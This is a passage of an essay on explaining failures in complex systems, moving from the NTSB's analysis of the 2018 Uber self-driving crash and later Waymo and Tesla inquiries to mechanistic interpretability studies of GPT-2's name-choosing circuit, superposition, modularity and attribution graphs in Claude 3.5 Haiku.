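Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on, varying the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It avoided her because braking gave her time to walk clear. Volvo made the car, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, ran the same model of car at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle on a closed course, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably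 before hitting it. These tests are the closest the report comes to an experiment on a single factor, and they are strong evidence that disabling the braking made a difference to the outcome.

Uber also ran a simulation, using its software from September 2018. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. That supports Uber's claim that the later software would have prevented the crash, but it can't show which change was responsible. By then the software kept an object's past positions when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber had removed the delay. The new version also labelled her correctly from the start, so the simulation didn't test how it would handle a label that kept changing.

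### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that operators used to interact with the system, but the tablet's records show that she had not touched it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond, enough time to prevent the crash.

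One explanation for why the operator wasn't watching the road is that she had chosen to look at her phone instead. The NTSB adds that people are very poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails, and that the rarer the failures are, the less often people detect them. It calls this automation complacency and cites studies of air traffic control and aviation crashes, among other settings. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. The research makes complacency a plausible explanation, but it describes people in general, so nobody can tell from it whether this operator would have put her phone away in a less reliable car.

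Uber had also removed or neglected several safeguards that might have kept the operator attentive or caught the failure. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, reasoning that the new tablet made recording easier. Cameras faced the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, even though the few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 had found 18 operators breaking the phone policy. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan. It trained operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people, but the software never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.

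The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing where she did, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The interventionist account does not support this ranking, because either an attentive operator or the Volvo's automatic braking would probably have prevented the crash. The ranking does make sense as an answer to a more specific contrastive question. The NTSB argues that developers should expect a system under development to fail, so the question is why a foreseeable failure killed someone when an operator was there to catch it. An engineer asking why the software did not brake four seconds earlier needs the table of labels and can ignore the operator's phone.

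### Simon's heated rooms

The NTSB could write such an explanation partly because Uber had built the software in stages with recorded results. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon explains why division into parts helps people understand a system. He describes nearly decomposable systems, whose subsystems interact only weakly with one another. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

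His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, while thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Take two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each, arranged so that A1 shares a wall with B1, and A2 with B2. Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which the temperature of cubicle i moves towards that of cubicle j, per hour and per degree of difference between them. With invented numbers, the matrix is:

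| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0 | 0.02 |
| B1 | 0.02 | 0 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | – |

The large numbers sit in two blocks, one for each room. Each cubicle's temperature changes according to

dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ(Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

Averaging the equations for the two cubicles in room A cancels the flow between them. If M stands for a room's average temperature, what remains is

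dM_A/dt = 0.02(M_B − M_A)

Suppose the cubicles start at 30°C and 20°C in room A, and at 16°C and 10°C in room B. After two hours, the cubicles within each room differ by less than 0.2 degrees, but the room averages still differ by 11.1 degrees, down from 12. That gap takes three days to shrink to 0.7 degrees. Room A's average depends only on the average in room B, so swapping the starting temperatures of room B's two cubicles would not affect it. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

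Changing every 0.02 to 1 is like replacing the insulated wall with another thin partition. The difference between the rooms then fades as fast as the differences within them, and is down to about 0.2 degrees after two hours. The rooms never settle before the building does. Someone who saw only the temperatures would have no reason to group the cubicles into these rooms.

Simon considers near-decomposability a very special property among conceivable systems, but a common one in nature and in human organisations. He suggests that we might largely fail to understand complex systems without this structure, because analysing them would take more memory and calculation than we have. He leaves open how far the world really has this structure and how far it only seems to because we notice only the parts that do.

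### Finding a fault between modules

Engineers divide driving software into perception, prediction and planning partly to get the benefit of Simon's walls. Each stage passes the next a short summary that people can record and read. The Tempe investigators could compare each summary with what was on the road and see where the errors began. Perception supplied a wrong label from the first detection. Prediction applied its rules correctly to that label and produced a wrong path. Planning did nothing until 1.5 seconds before impact because the predicted path showed nothing to avoid.

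Simon's example of a safe shows how much work such checks can save. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve one dial at a time and needs about five hundred. A readable result at each stage of a driving system helps an investigator in roughly the same way, by letting them check one stage at a time.

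But the clicks help only if each dial has a correct setting regardless of the others, and the parts of Uber's system were not like that. Perception kept changing the woman's label, and prediction discarded her past positions. Either would have done less harm without the other. The one-second delay assumed an operator who was watching the road, and the software did not alert her when it began. Relying on one operator was riskier because the Volvo's factory automatic braking was off, since its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other even though each was sound on its own. Repairing perception alone might have prevented this crash, but so might restoring the factory braking, so preventing the crash by repairing one part would not show that the part was the whole cause.

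Having separate modules therefore did not make Uber's software nearly decomposable. The label that connected perception to prediction contained very little information, but changing it had a strong and fast effect. A new label erased the woman's history at once, while heat takes days to pass through Simon's insulated walls. Simon also observes that people tend to describe a complex object as an outline of parts and subparts. Such an outline has no place for detailed relations between subparts of different parts, so they easily get lost. The rule that erased the history when the label changed is one such relation.

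The operator and the software fit his description better. During the last six seconds, nothing the software computed affected where she was looking until almost the end. If the NTSB is right about complacency, the software did affect her attention over months, through its overall failure rate rather than any particular label. The NTSB couldn't have found this influence in a log of the final seconds, so it had to look in company records and research on other operators.

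In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson treat decomposition and localisation as rules of thumb that guide research but sometimes mislead it. In a system that is not nearly decomposable, what one part does depends on what the others are doing, so a researcher may credit a single part with an effect that comes from how the parts are organised. In the 1890s, Eduard Buchner showed that yeast juice without living cells could ferment sugar, and he attributed fermentation to one substance, zymase. Biochemists later found a chain of reactions involving many enzymes. Buchner's mistake was productive because it led people to search inside the cell, and Bechtel and Richardson accept that science often advances this way. Similarly, an investigator who blames a crash on "the perception module" has a good starting point but may not have a full explanation.

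### Without designed boundaries

Developers can also train a driving system end to end. In the purest version, a single network turns sensor data into steering and braking commands, and training adjusts all its parameters together to improve those commands. In other versions, developers keep separate stages but train them jointly. End-to-end training favours whatever intermediate numbers lead to better driving, whether or not people can interpret them.

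Suppose the car that crashed in Tempe had been controlled by a single neural network. The table would still include the speeds, but it would lack the labels and predicted paths unless the developers had trained the network to produce them as extra outputs. An extra output of "bicycle" would not show that the braking depended on that label. Investigators could replay the recorded scene with the bicycle removed, or with the woman on a crosswalk, and see when the network braked. Such tests can identify which features of the scene affect the braking, but not how the network processes them. To repair the fault, engineers would probably have to retrain the network and test all its driving again, because the same parameters affect its behaviour in many situations.

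This doesn't make the modular design safer. A network that learned directly from sequences of images would have no written rule that deleted an object's history when its label changed, and it might learn to respond to sideways movement by any kind of object. It could also learn an equally damaging behaviour that reading its code would not reveal. A trained network may still contain distinct parts that nobody designed, but finding them takes separate experiments.

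Recent official inquiries into driverless cars do not yet allow a full comparison with Tempe. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arms out while children boarded. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

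This preliminary account cites the vehicles' positions, the question and the answer, and draws on video evidence. It leaves out what the worker could see, what the software had computed about the bus, and why a one-word answer was enough for the car to proceed. The answer is an obvious candidate for the difference-maker, since the car stood still until the answer came, but the account reports no test in which the car received "Yes" instead. Here too, the failure may lie in how a human and a machine worked together. Uber's software relied on an operator without alerting her in time, whereas Waymo's software did ask a person but got a wrong answer.

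Other incidents may have had other causes. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into Waymo cars' behaviour around school buses in October 2025 (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In December, Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports Waymo's explanation that a software issue had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then proceeding. It also reports the Austin school district's statement that five incidents took place in November, after Waymo had issued an earlier update to resolve the problem. If that is right, Waymo's first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, or the update did not fully correct the fault it identified. "A software issue"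 is too vague an explanation to distinguish between these possibilities.

Eleven days after the January incident in Austin, another empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who had run into the road between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) says that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but not when the software detected the child or what path it predicted for her, so nobody could yet make a table like the one for Tempe. Neither preliminary account says whether Waymo's software consists of separately built stages or was trained as a whole.

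For the school bus incidents, Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

A regulator can identify what a system failed to do before anyone has found the part responsible. NHTSA is investigating Tesla's FSD, which requires a driver to supervise it, after nine crashes, one of them fatal. It describes the problem as a failure of the "degradation detection system" to detect that poor visibility has impaired FSD and to warn the driver. This description does not specify whether the fault lies in recognising poor visibility, in deciding when to warn, or in the connection between them. In July 2026, while the inquiry was still open, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

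## GPT-2's choice of names and the search for parts in a trained network

Researchers must find any parts a trained network has by experiment, without the designed stages that guided the Uber investigators. The most studied circuit accounts for a very small piece of behaviour. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

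In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 chooses between names. They worked at Redwood Research, not at OpenAI, which built GPT-2, but they could alter the model freely because its weights are public. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. In every sentence, one of two people gives something to the other or speaks to them, and the correct next word is the name that has appeared only once.

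A *logit* is the raw score that the model gives to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The difference between two logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = log(P(Mary) / P(John))

The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John". GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences.

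An explanation based on this measure covers why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it prefers a name to "the" or "her". Those alternatives matter, since the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a benchmark, reports that GPT-2 small answers 79.7% of cases correctly, a lower figure that may reflect stricter scoring.

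### How the heads pick a name

GPT-2 small keeps a list of numbers for each token and revises it over 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 *attention heads*, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which works on each position separately. A head computes a *query* for the current position and a *key* for that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its position gets. The head mixes information from these positions in proportion to their shares and adds the result to the current position's list. After the last layer, the list at the final position determines the logits.

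Each word's share of a head's attention is proportional to the exponential of its match score. Suppose "Mary" and "John" each score 2. Ignoring the other words, each name gets half the attention. If something lowers the score for "John" to 0, "Mary" gets 88% and "John" gets 12%.

According to Wang and colleagues, the model chooses the name in roughly this way:

1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. *Induction heads* do the same job by a detour. *Previous token heads* have already copied information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went", and the induction heads attend to that word.
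2. At the last word, "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John". Their output changes the queries of the name mover heads so that "John" matches less well.
3. *Name mover heads*, also at "to", therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and they raise the logit of whichever name they attend to.

These steps involve 16 heads. Two *negative name movers* lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps because hedging reduced the penalty for confident mistakes during training. Eight more heads normally contribute little and act as backups, bringing the total to 26 of the model's 144 heads.

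### Patching one run into another

Attention shares alone are weak evidence for such a story. Millière and Buckner point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that pictures of attention cannot show how information flows through a network, and that finding out requires intervening on it. *Activation patching* is one way to intervene. Researchers run the model on two inputs, save its internal activity, and replace a component's activity in one run with its activity from the other. If the output changes, the component carried information that differed between the inputs and affected the result.

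Wang and colleagues took their second input from sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". No name is repeated, so the sentence gives no clue to which one is the answer. Like the placebo line of instructions in the first section, it removes the information in question and keeps the rest of the text unchanged.

Ordinary patching lets a change in one head spread through every later head. To trace direct connections, Wang and colleagues invented *path patching*, which freezes the other heads at their original values so that the change can reach only a chosen target. Working backwards from the output, they found the name movers by patching the paths to the logits, then found four S-inhibition heads by patching the paths to the name movers' queries, and so on towards the input. They also tested the heads' supposed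 functions separately. When they simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among its five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The most convincing experiment concerns what the S-inhibition heads pass on. They could steer the name movers away from the name "John" or away from the place where it first occurred. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is still the repeated name, but his first mention now stands where Mary's used to. Wang and colleagues inserted the S-inhibition heads' output from sentences like this into the run on the original sentence. They did the same with other combinations of names and places, and measured the average logit difference:

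| Name signal | Original place | Swapped place |
|---|---|---|
| original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative number means that the model gave "John" the higher score, even though its input was still the original sentence. The results roughly fit 2.31p + 0.99n, where p is 1 for the original place and −1 for the swapped one, and n is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or swapped name, so the place matters more than twice as much as the name. Nobody could have learned that from the model's answers to ordinary sentences, because the two signals always agree in them.

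### Changing the part and changing the whole

A head can be active during a task without helping to perform it. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called *mutual manipulability* for identifying the parts that do help. As *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises it, the component must be a part of the system, and ideal interventions on either the component or the system must change the other. For example, damage to a brain region impairs memory, and giving someone a memory task changes activity in that region.

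The S-inhibition heads pass the test in both directions. Patching them changes which name the model chooses, and changing the task changes what they attend to. When Wang and colleagues used sentences that repeated Mary's name as well as John's, the heads also attended to the second "Mary".

The philosophers Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini object that the second half of the test is impossible if "intervention" has Woodward's strict meaning, because a whole and its part cannot vary independently. In GPT-2's case, an experimenter changes the task by changing the sentence, which affects the heads directly as well as the final choice. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply by distinguishing how scientists find out that a part matters from what it means for the part to matter. Paired experiments, one on the part and one on the whole,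 provide evidence that the part lies causally between the start of the process and its end. This reply suits a neural network well, because every head sits between the text and the logits, and researchers can alter what enters it or what leaves it.

### Three scores for a circuit

Testing heads one at a time can't show that the list is complete, so Wang and colleagues disabled every head outside the circuit. They replaced each head's output with its average over the three-name sentences. Setting outputs to zero had given noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network depend on a usual level of activity. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes information about which name.

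Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model, C the circuit and K a set of heads inside the circuit. The paper defines three scores:

- *Faithfulness* compares F(C) with F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit alone achieved 87% of the model's 3.56.
- *Completeness* requires F(C without K) to stay close to F(M without K), whichever heads K contains. If the circuit has left out something important, disabling K will hurt the circuit much more than the model. Random choices of K gave small gaps, as did removing whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found gaps as large as 3.09.
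- *Minimality* requires every head to make a difference once some suitable set of others is missing. Each head changed F by at least 1% of the model's score.

A gap of 3.09 is nearly as large as the whole effect, so the circuit fails the hardest version of the completeness test. The sets of heads that exposed the failure mixed several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common. Faithfulness was also easy to achieve. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backups and the negative name movers, had a gap of only 0.1, but removing whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete.

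The explanation was more useful for making predictions. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues therefore added a middle sentence, for example one in which Mary has a good day, so that her name also occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should make more use of such behavioural evidence, because how a system fails in unusual cases can rule out some of its possible mechanisms.

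The 26 heads also depend on parts that the explanation leaves out. Wang and colleagues kept all the MLPs running. Disabling any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but disabling all the MLPs after the first layer together made the model unable to do the task. The explanation also omits why training produced these heads and how software turns the probabilities into a word on a screen. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) limits its definition of the field to explaining the network in isolation from the rest of the system, which excludes that software.

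### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any other heads that do the same job. These three had the largest direct effect on the right answer, yet the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the name instead, and one of the negative name movers had started to increase the logit difference.

In an invented example of how this affects an ablation, head A adds 3 units to the logit difference, other components add 1, and head B adds 2 only when A is missing.

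| Disabled | From A | From B | From the rest | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | – |
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Disabling A lowers performance by 1 unit, although A was contributing 3. Disabling B doesn't change performance, so someone who tested one head at a time would call A minor and B irrelevant. If the experimenter disables A and holds B at zero, performance falls by 3. Both figures for A are correct. The drop of 3 is what A adds while B stays as it was, and the drop of 1 is what an engineer would see after deleting A from a working model.

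Backups make mutual manipulability harder to apply, because whether B counts as a part depends on whether A is working. Wang and colleagues suspected that backups arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them, but they did not test this.

### Neurons with several jobs

Researchers could at least label whole heads in the name circuit. They often can't label a single neuron, because the same neuron responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers explain this by *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of neuron activity.

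Two neurons can hold three features in this way. For example, feature 1 could produce the activity (1, 0), feature 2 (−0.5, 0.87) and feature 3 (−0.5, −0.87), which form three arrows 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network multiplies the current activity by that feature's arrow, number by number, and adds the products. When only feature 1 is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so if later neurons output 0 for negative values, only feature 1 registers. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both still register and feature 3 does not. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore saves neurons as long as the features seldom all occur at once.

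The first neuron contributes to all three features, so disabling it damages all of them. A researcher who described the network neuron by neuron would find no single neuron that represents feature 2, although the direction (−0.5, 0.87) represents it quite reliably.

### Modules that single neurons hide

If features can be directions, two tasks might occupy separate sets of directions even if every neuron takes part in both. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) defines three kinds of modularity. In *unit-level* modularity, the two tasks use different neurons. In *orthogonal* modularity, a rotation of the activity space separates them. *Linear* modularity also allows reversible linear maps that stretch and skew the space, within a limit. A network that meets one of these definitions also meets any that follow it.

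Let a be the activity that serves one task and b the activity that serves another. Two neurons might combine them in any of these ways:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | What separates a from b |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | nothing further |
| (a − b)/√2 | (a + b)/√2 | a rotation by 45 degrees |
| a + b | b | subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 |

In the middle row, disabling either neuron harms both tasks, while removing *a* after the rotation harms only one. No rotation separates *a* and *b* in the last row, because the directions that carry them are not at right angles.

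For a real network, Saha and colleagues train a map Q that turns the activity h into z = Qh and divides z into three blocks, one for each task and a remainder. They then set one task's block to zero at every step, convert the result back into neuron activity and let the network run on. The test is a *double dissociation*, a standard of evidence from the study of brain damage. Removing the first block must impair the first task and spare the second, and removing the second block must do the reverse. (If only one of these held, the impaired task might simply be the more fragile.) Their index is

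DDI = max(min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0)

where s₁ and s₂ are the intended losses of accuracy and c₁ and c₂ are the losses on the task that should have been spared.

One experiment used ten small recurrent networks, which process a signal step by step. A cue indicated whether to judge the motion or the colour of a noisy display, and the networks were right 87.2% of the time on both tasks. Removing the motion block cut accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Removing the colour block cut it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The intended losses are 0.364 and 0.314, and the collateral losses are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Because guessing gets half the answers right, even a perfect separation would probably score only about 0.37. Grouping neurons or rotating the space produced almost no dissociation.

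The main result comes from recurrent networks of 256 units that had learned 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues compared a task of responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with one of picking the stronger of two stimuli. They trained networks with two activation functions, softplus and tanh, which turn a unit's summed input into its output. Softplus outputs are always positive, while tanh outputs run from −1 to 1 and level off at both ends.

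| Activation function | Units | Rotation | General linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Earlier researchers had concluded from the mixed activity of single units that tanh networks lacked modules. A better search for groups of units raised the networks' score only to 0.08, so the rotation revealed something that grouping units could not. The 0.47 somewhat overstates the result, however. An appendix gives the same figure as the maximum over all the block sizes and limits on stretching that the researchers tried.

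A flexible enough map might create a separation that the network doesn't have. The appendices contain good evidence against this. In the motion and colour networks, the trained maps averaged 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. In the 11-task networks, pairs of tasks that share much of their computation never scored above 0.052, even with the most favourable settings. The method can therefore indicate that two tasks are not separable.

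The evidence from image and language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues report in their abstract that content and style, and syntax and meaning, dissociate "under subspace ablation", but their experiments on these models mostly test retrieval. They took an image, found its nearest neighbours within one block, and counted how many shared its content or its style. In one image model, Swin Base, neighbours in the style block matched the image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content block did. When the blocks were only regroupings of neurons, the ratio was about 1. ResNets, an older family of image models, showed little separation with any map. The appendices add controls with random labels and different block sizes, but these also measure retrieval. Saha and colleagues name as a next step removing the content block and checking whether object recognition suffers.

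Their own results show why that step matters. In the motion and colour networks, an older method found single directions that predicted the strength of the motion or colour signal fairly well, but removing any one of them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Millière and Buckner compare such findings to using the ripples on a pond to work out which block letters somebody threw in, even though the pond itself doesn't use that information.

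### Many circuits for one behaviour

Interventions narrow down the possible explanations of a network, but they may not reduce them to one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough for an exhaustive search, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. Two of the procedures that give this result are:

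(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The researchers first ran every subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then interpreted the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. For example, suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. The neuron computes "A or B" if anything above 0.5 counts as "yes", but "A and B" if the threshold is 1.5. The surrounding neurons rule out some combinations of interpretations but leave many others.

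Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate procedures and looking for neurons that behaved like the procedures' intermediate steps. If an experimenter gives those neurons the values they would have for another input, the output should change exactly as it would under the procedure. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the decline levelled off after four gates. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour.

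Some of this abundance comes from a lenient test, which a circuit can pass by producing the behaviour on its own, even if the complete network doesn't rely on it. GPT-2's 13-head circuit was similarly faithful but incomplete. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they held up under interventions. All these networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might shrink in large language models, but they think anyone who expects it to should show why.

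How much it matters that a network has several explanations depends on how they differ. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats circuits that share one interpretation as different implementations of it, so 85 circuits may not be 85 explanations. The two XOR procedures, however, conflict because they require different intermediate results. Méloux and colleagues cite a precedent from physics: the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept several explanations.

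### One true decomposition

Much of the research on circuits assumes that a network has one correct set of parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as "carving neural networks at their joints". Williams and colleagues doubt that a network must have such joints. The number of features a search method finds depends on the experimenter's settings, which is a failure only if the network has a true number of features. Biologists study both cells and organs without asking which is the correct unit. Williams and colleagues recommend a similar *explanatory pluralism*, which judges a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

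Pluralism about how to divide a network into parts fits much of the evidence. Someone who wants to know why GPT-2 fails when both names are repeated can treat the S-inhibition heads as one part, while someone who plans to delete a head needs to know about each backup. Pluralism still allows some divisions to be better than others. Saha and colleagues showed by experiment that rotated blocks are a better choice of part for the tanh networks than individual neurons, which are a poor one.

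Specifying the purpose and level of detail helps less with the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues held both fixed and the explanations still conflicted. Two of these explanations may predict the same output for every input but different results when an engineer disables a particular neuron. In that case, the engineer has to disable the neuron to see which prediction is right. If no possible intervention would tell the explanations apart, it is hard to see what would make one of them the true decomposition.

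Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object to mechanistic interpretability as a whole. They claim that years of work have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves, and they blame a flawed assumption underlying the field. In their view, neural networks are complex systems that resist explanation from the bottom up. They begin with Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to give lower priority to sparse autoencoders, its leading tool for finding features.

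Williams and colleagues respond in a footnote to the charge that mechanistic explanation is reductionist. They argue that a mechanistic explanation need not describe the smallest parts, because a mechanism nested inside another is no more real than the one that contains it. For example, "The model suppresses the repeated name and copies the other" is a mechanistic explanation, though it doesn't refer to neurons.

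That answers the claim that such explanations must be reductive well, but it does not show that they have been worth the effort. The name circuit took a team of researchers to find, covers one kind of sentence, and still fails its hardest test. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that researchers mostly study circuits one at a time and have few general principles about which ones a network will contain or how they fit together. When Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they again found a small number of heads that directly affected the choice of name, but some of these heads attended to neither Mary nor John.

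## How Claude adds two numbers and how much internal detail is enough

Finding the name circuit in GPT-2 took a whole research project. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method. When it works, a trained person can get an overall picture of how the model handles one prompt in an hour or two. The researchers used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024 and that people were still using when the paper appeared in March 2025. They worked for Anthropic, which has not released Haiku's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the same model. One of their simplest cases is the sum 36 + 59.

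### A stand-in with readable parts

Haiku's neurons, like GPT-2's, often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's MLPs, which are its blocks of neurons. The transcoder has 30 million units, called features. Training penalised it for using many features at once, so only about 235 are active for an average token. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading passages that activate it.

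Let xₖ be Haiku's list of numbers for a token at layer k, and yₗ the output of the MLP at layer l. The transcoder computes

aₖ = φ(Eₖxₖ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

where φ sets weak activity to zero, aₖ lists the activity of the features at layer k, and ŷₗ is the imitation of yₗ. Training sets the weights in E and D. An early feature can contribute directly to the imitation of every later MLP, which makes the resulting diagrams shorter.

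Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*, which matches the original only roughly. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. For an 18-layer test model, the paper's best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. These prompts excluded any that the original got wrong or that were easy for it.

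To study a single prompt, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed and hold the attention shares at the values they had in Haiku. The repaired replacement then gives exactly Haiku's output on that prompt, though it may get there in a different way. Its computation can be drawn as an *attribution graph*, in which arrows show how much each active feature raised or lowered others. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

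Aₛₜ = aₛwₛₜ

which is the activity of s times the weight that connects it to t. The arrows into t add up to its total input. Suppose one feature contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, another contributes 0.5, and an *error node*, which stands for what the transcoder missed, contributes 0.3. The total is 2.0, and 15% of it remains unexplained.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output, and researchers group related features by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they then test the results on Haiku itself. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Haiku and activated features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

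### Two paths to 95

For 36 + 59, one path in the graph deals with rough size. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another path deals with last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table and leads to features for sums ending in 5. Each path alone leaves several possible answers. Together they favour 95, because 85 and 105 are further from 92. (The full graph also contains size estimates of intermediate precision.)

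The researchers could check their labels unusually thoroughly for arithmetic, because they could record every feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they had looked only at passages of text, they had thought the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 detected any sum ending in 5.

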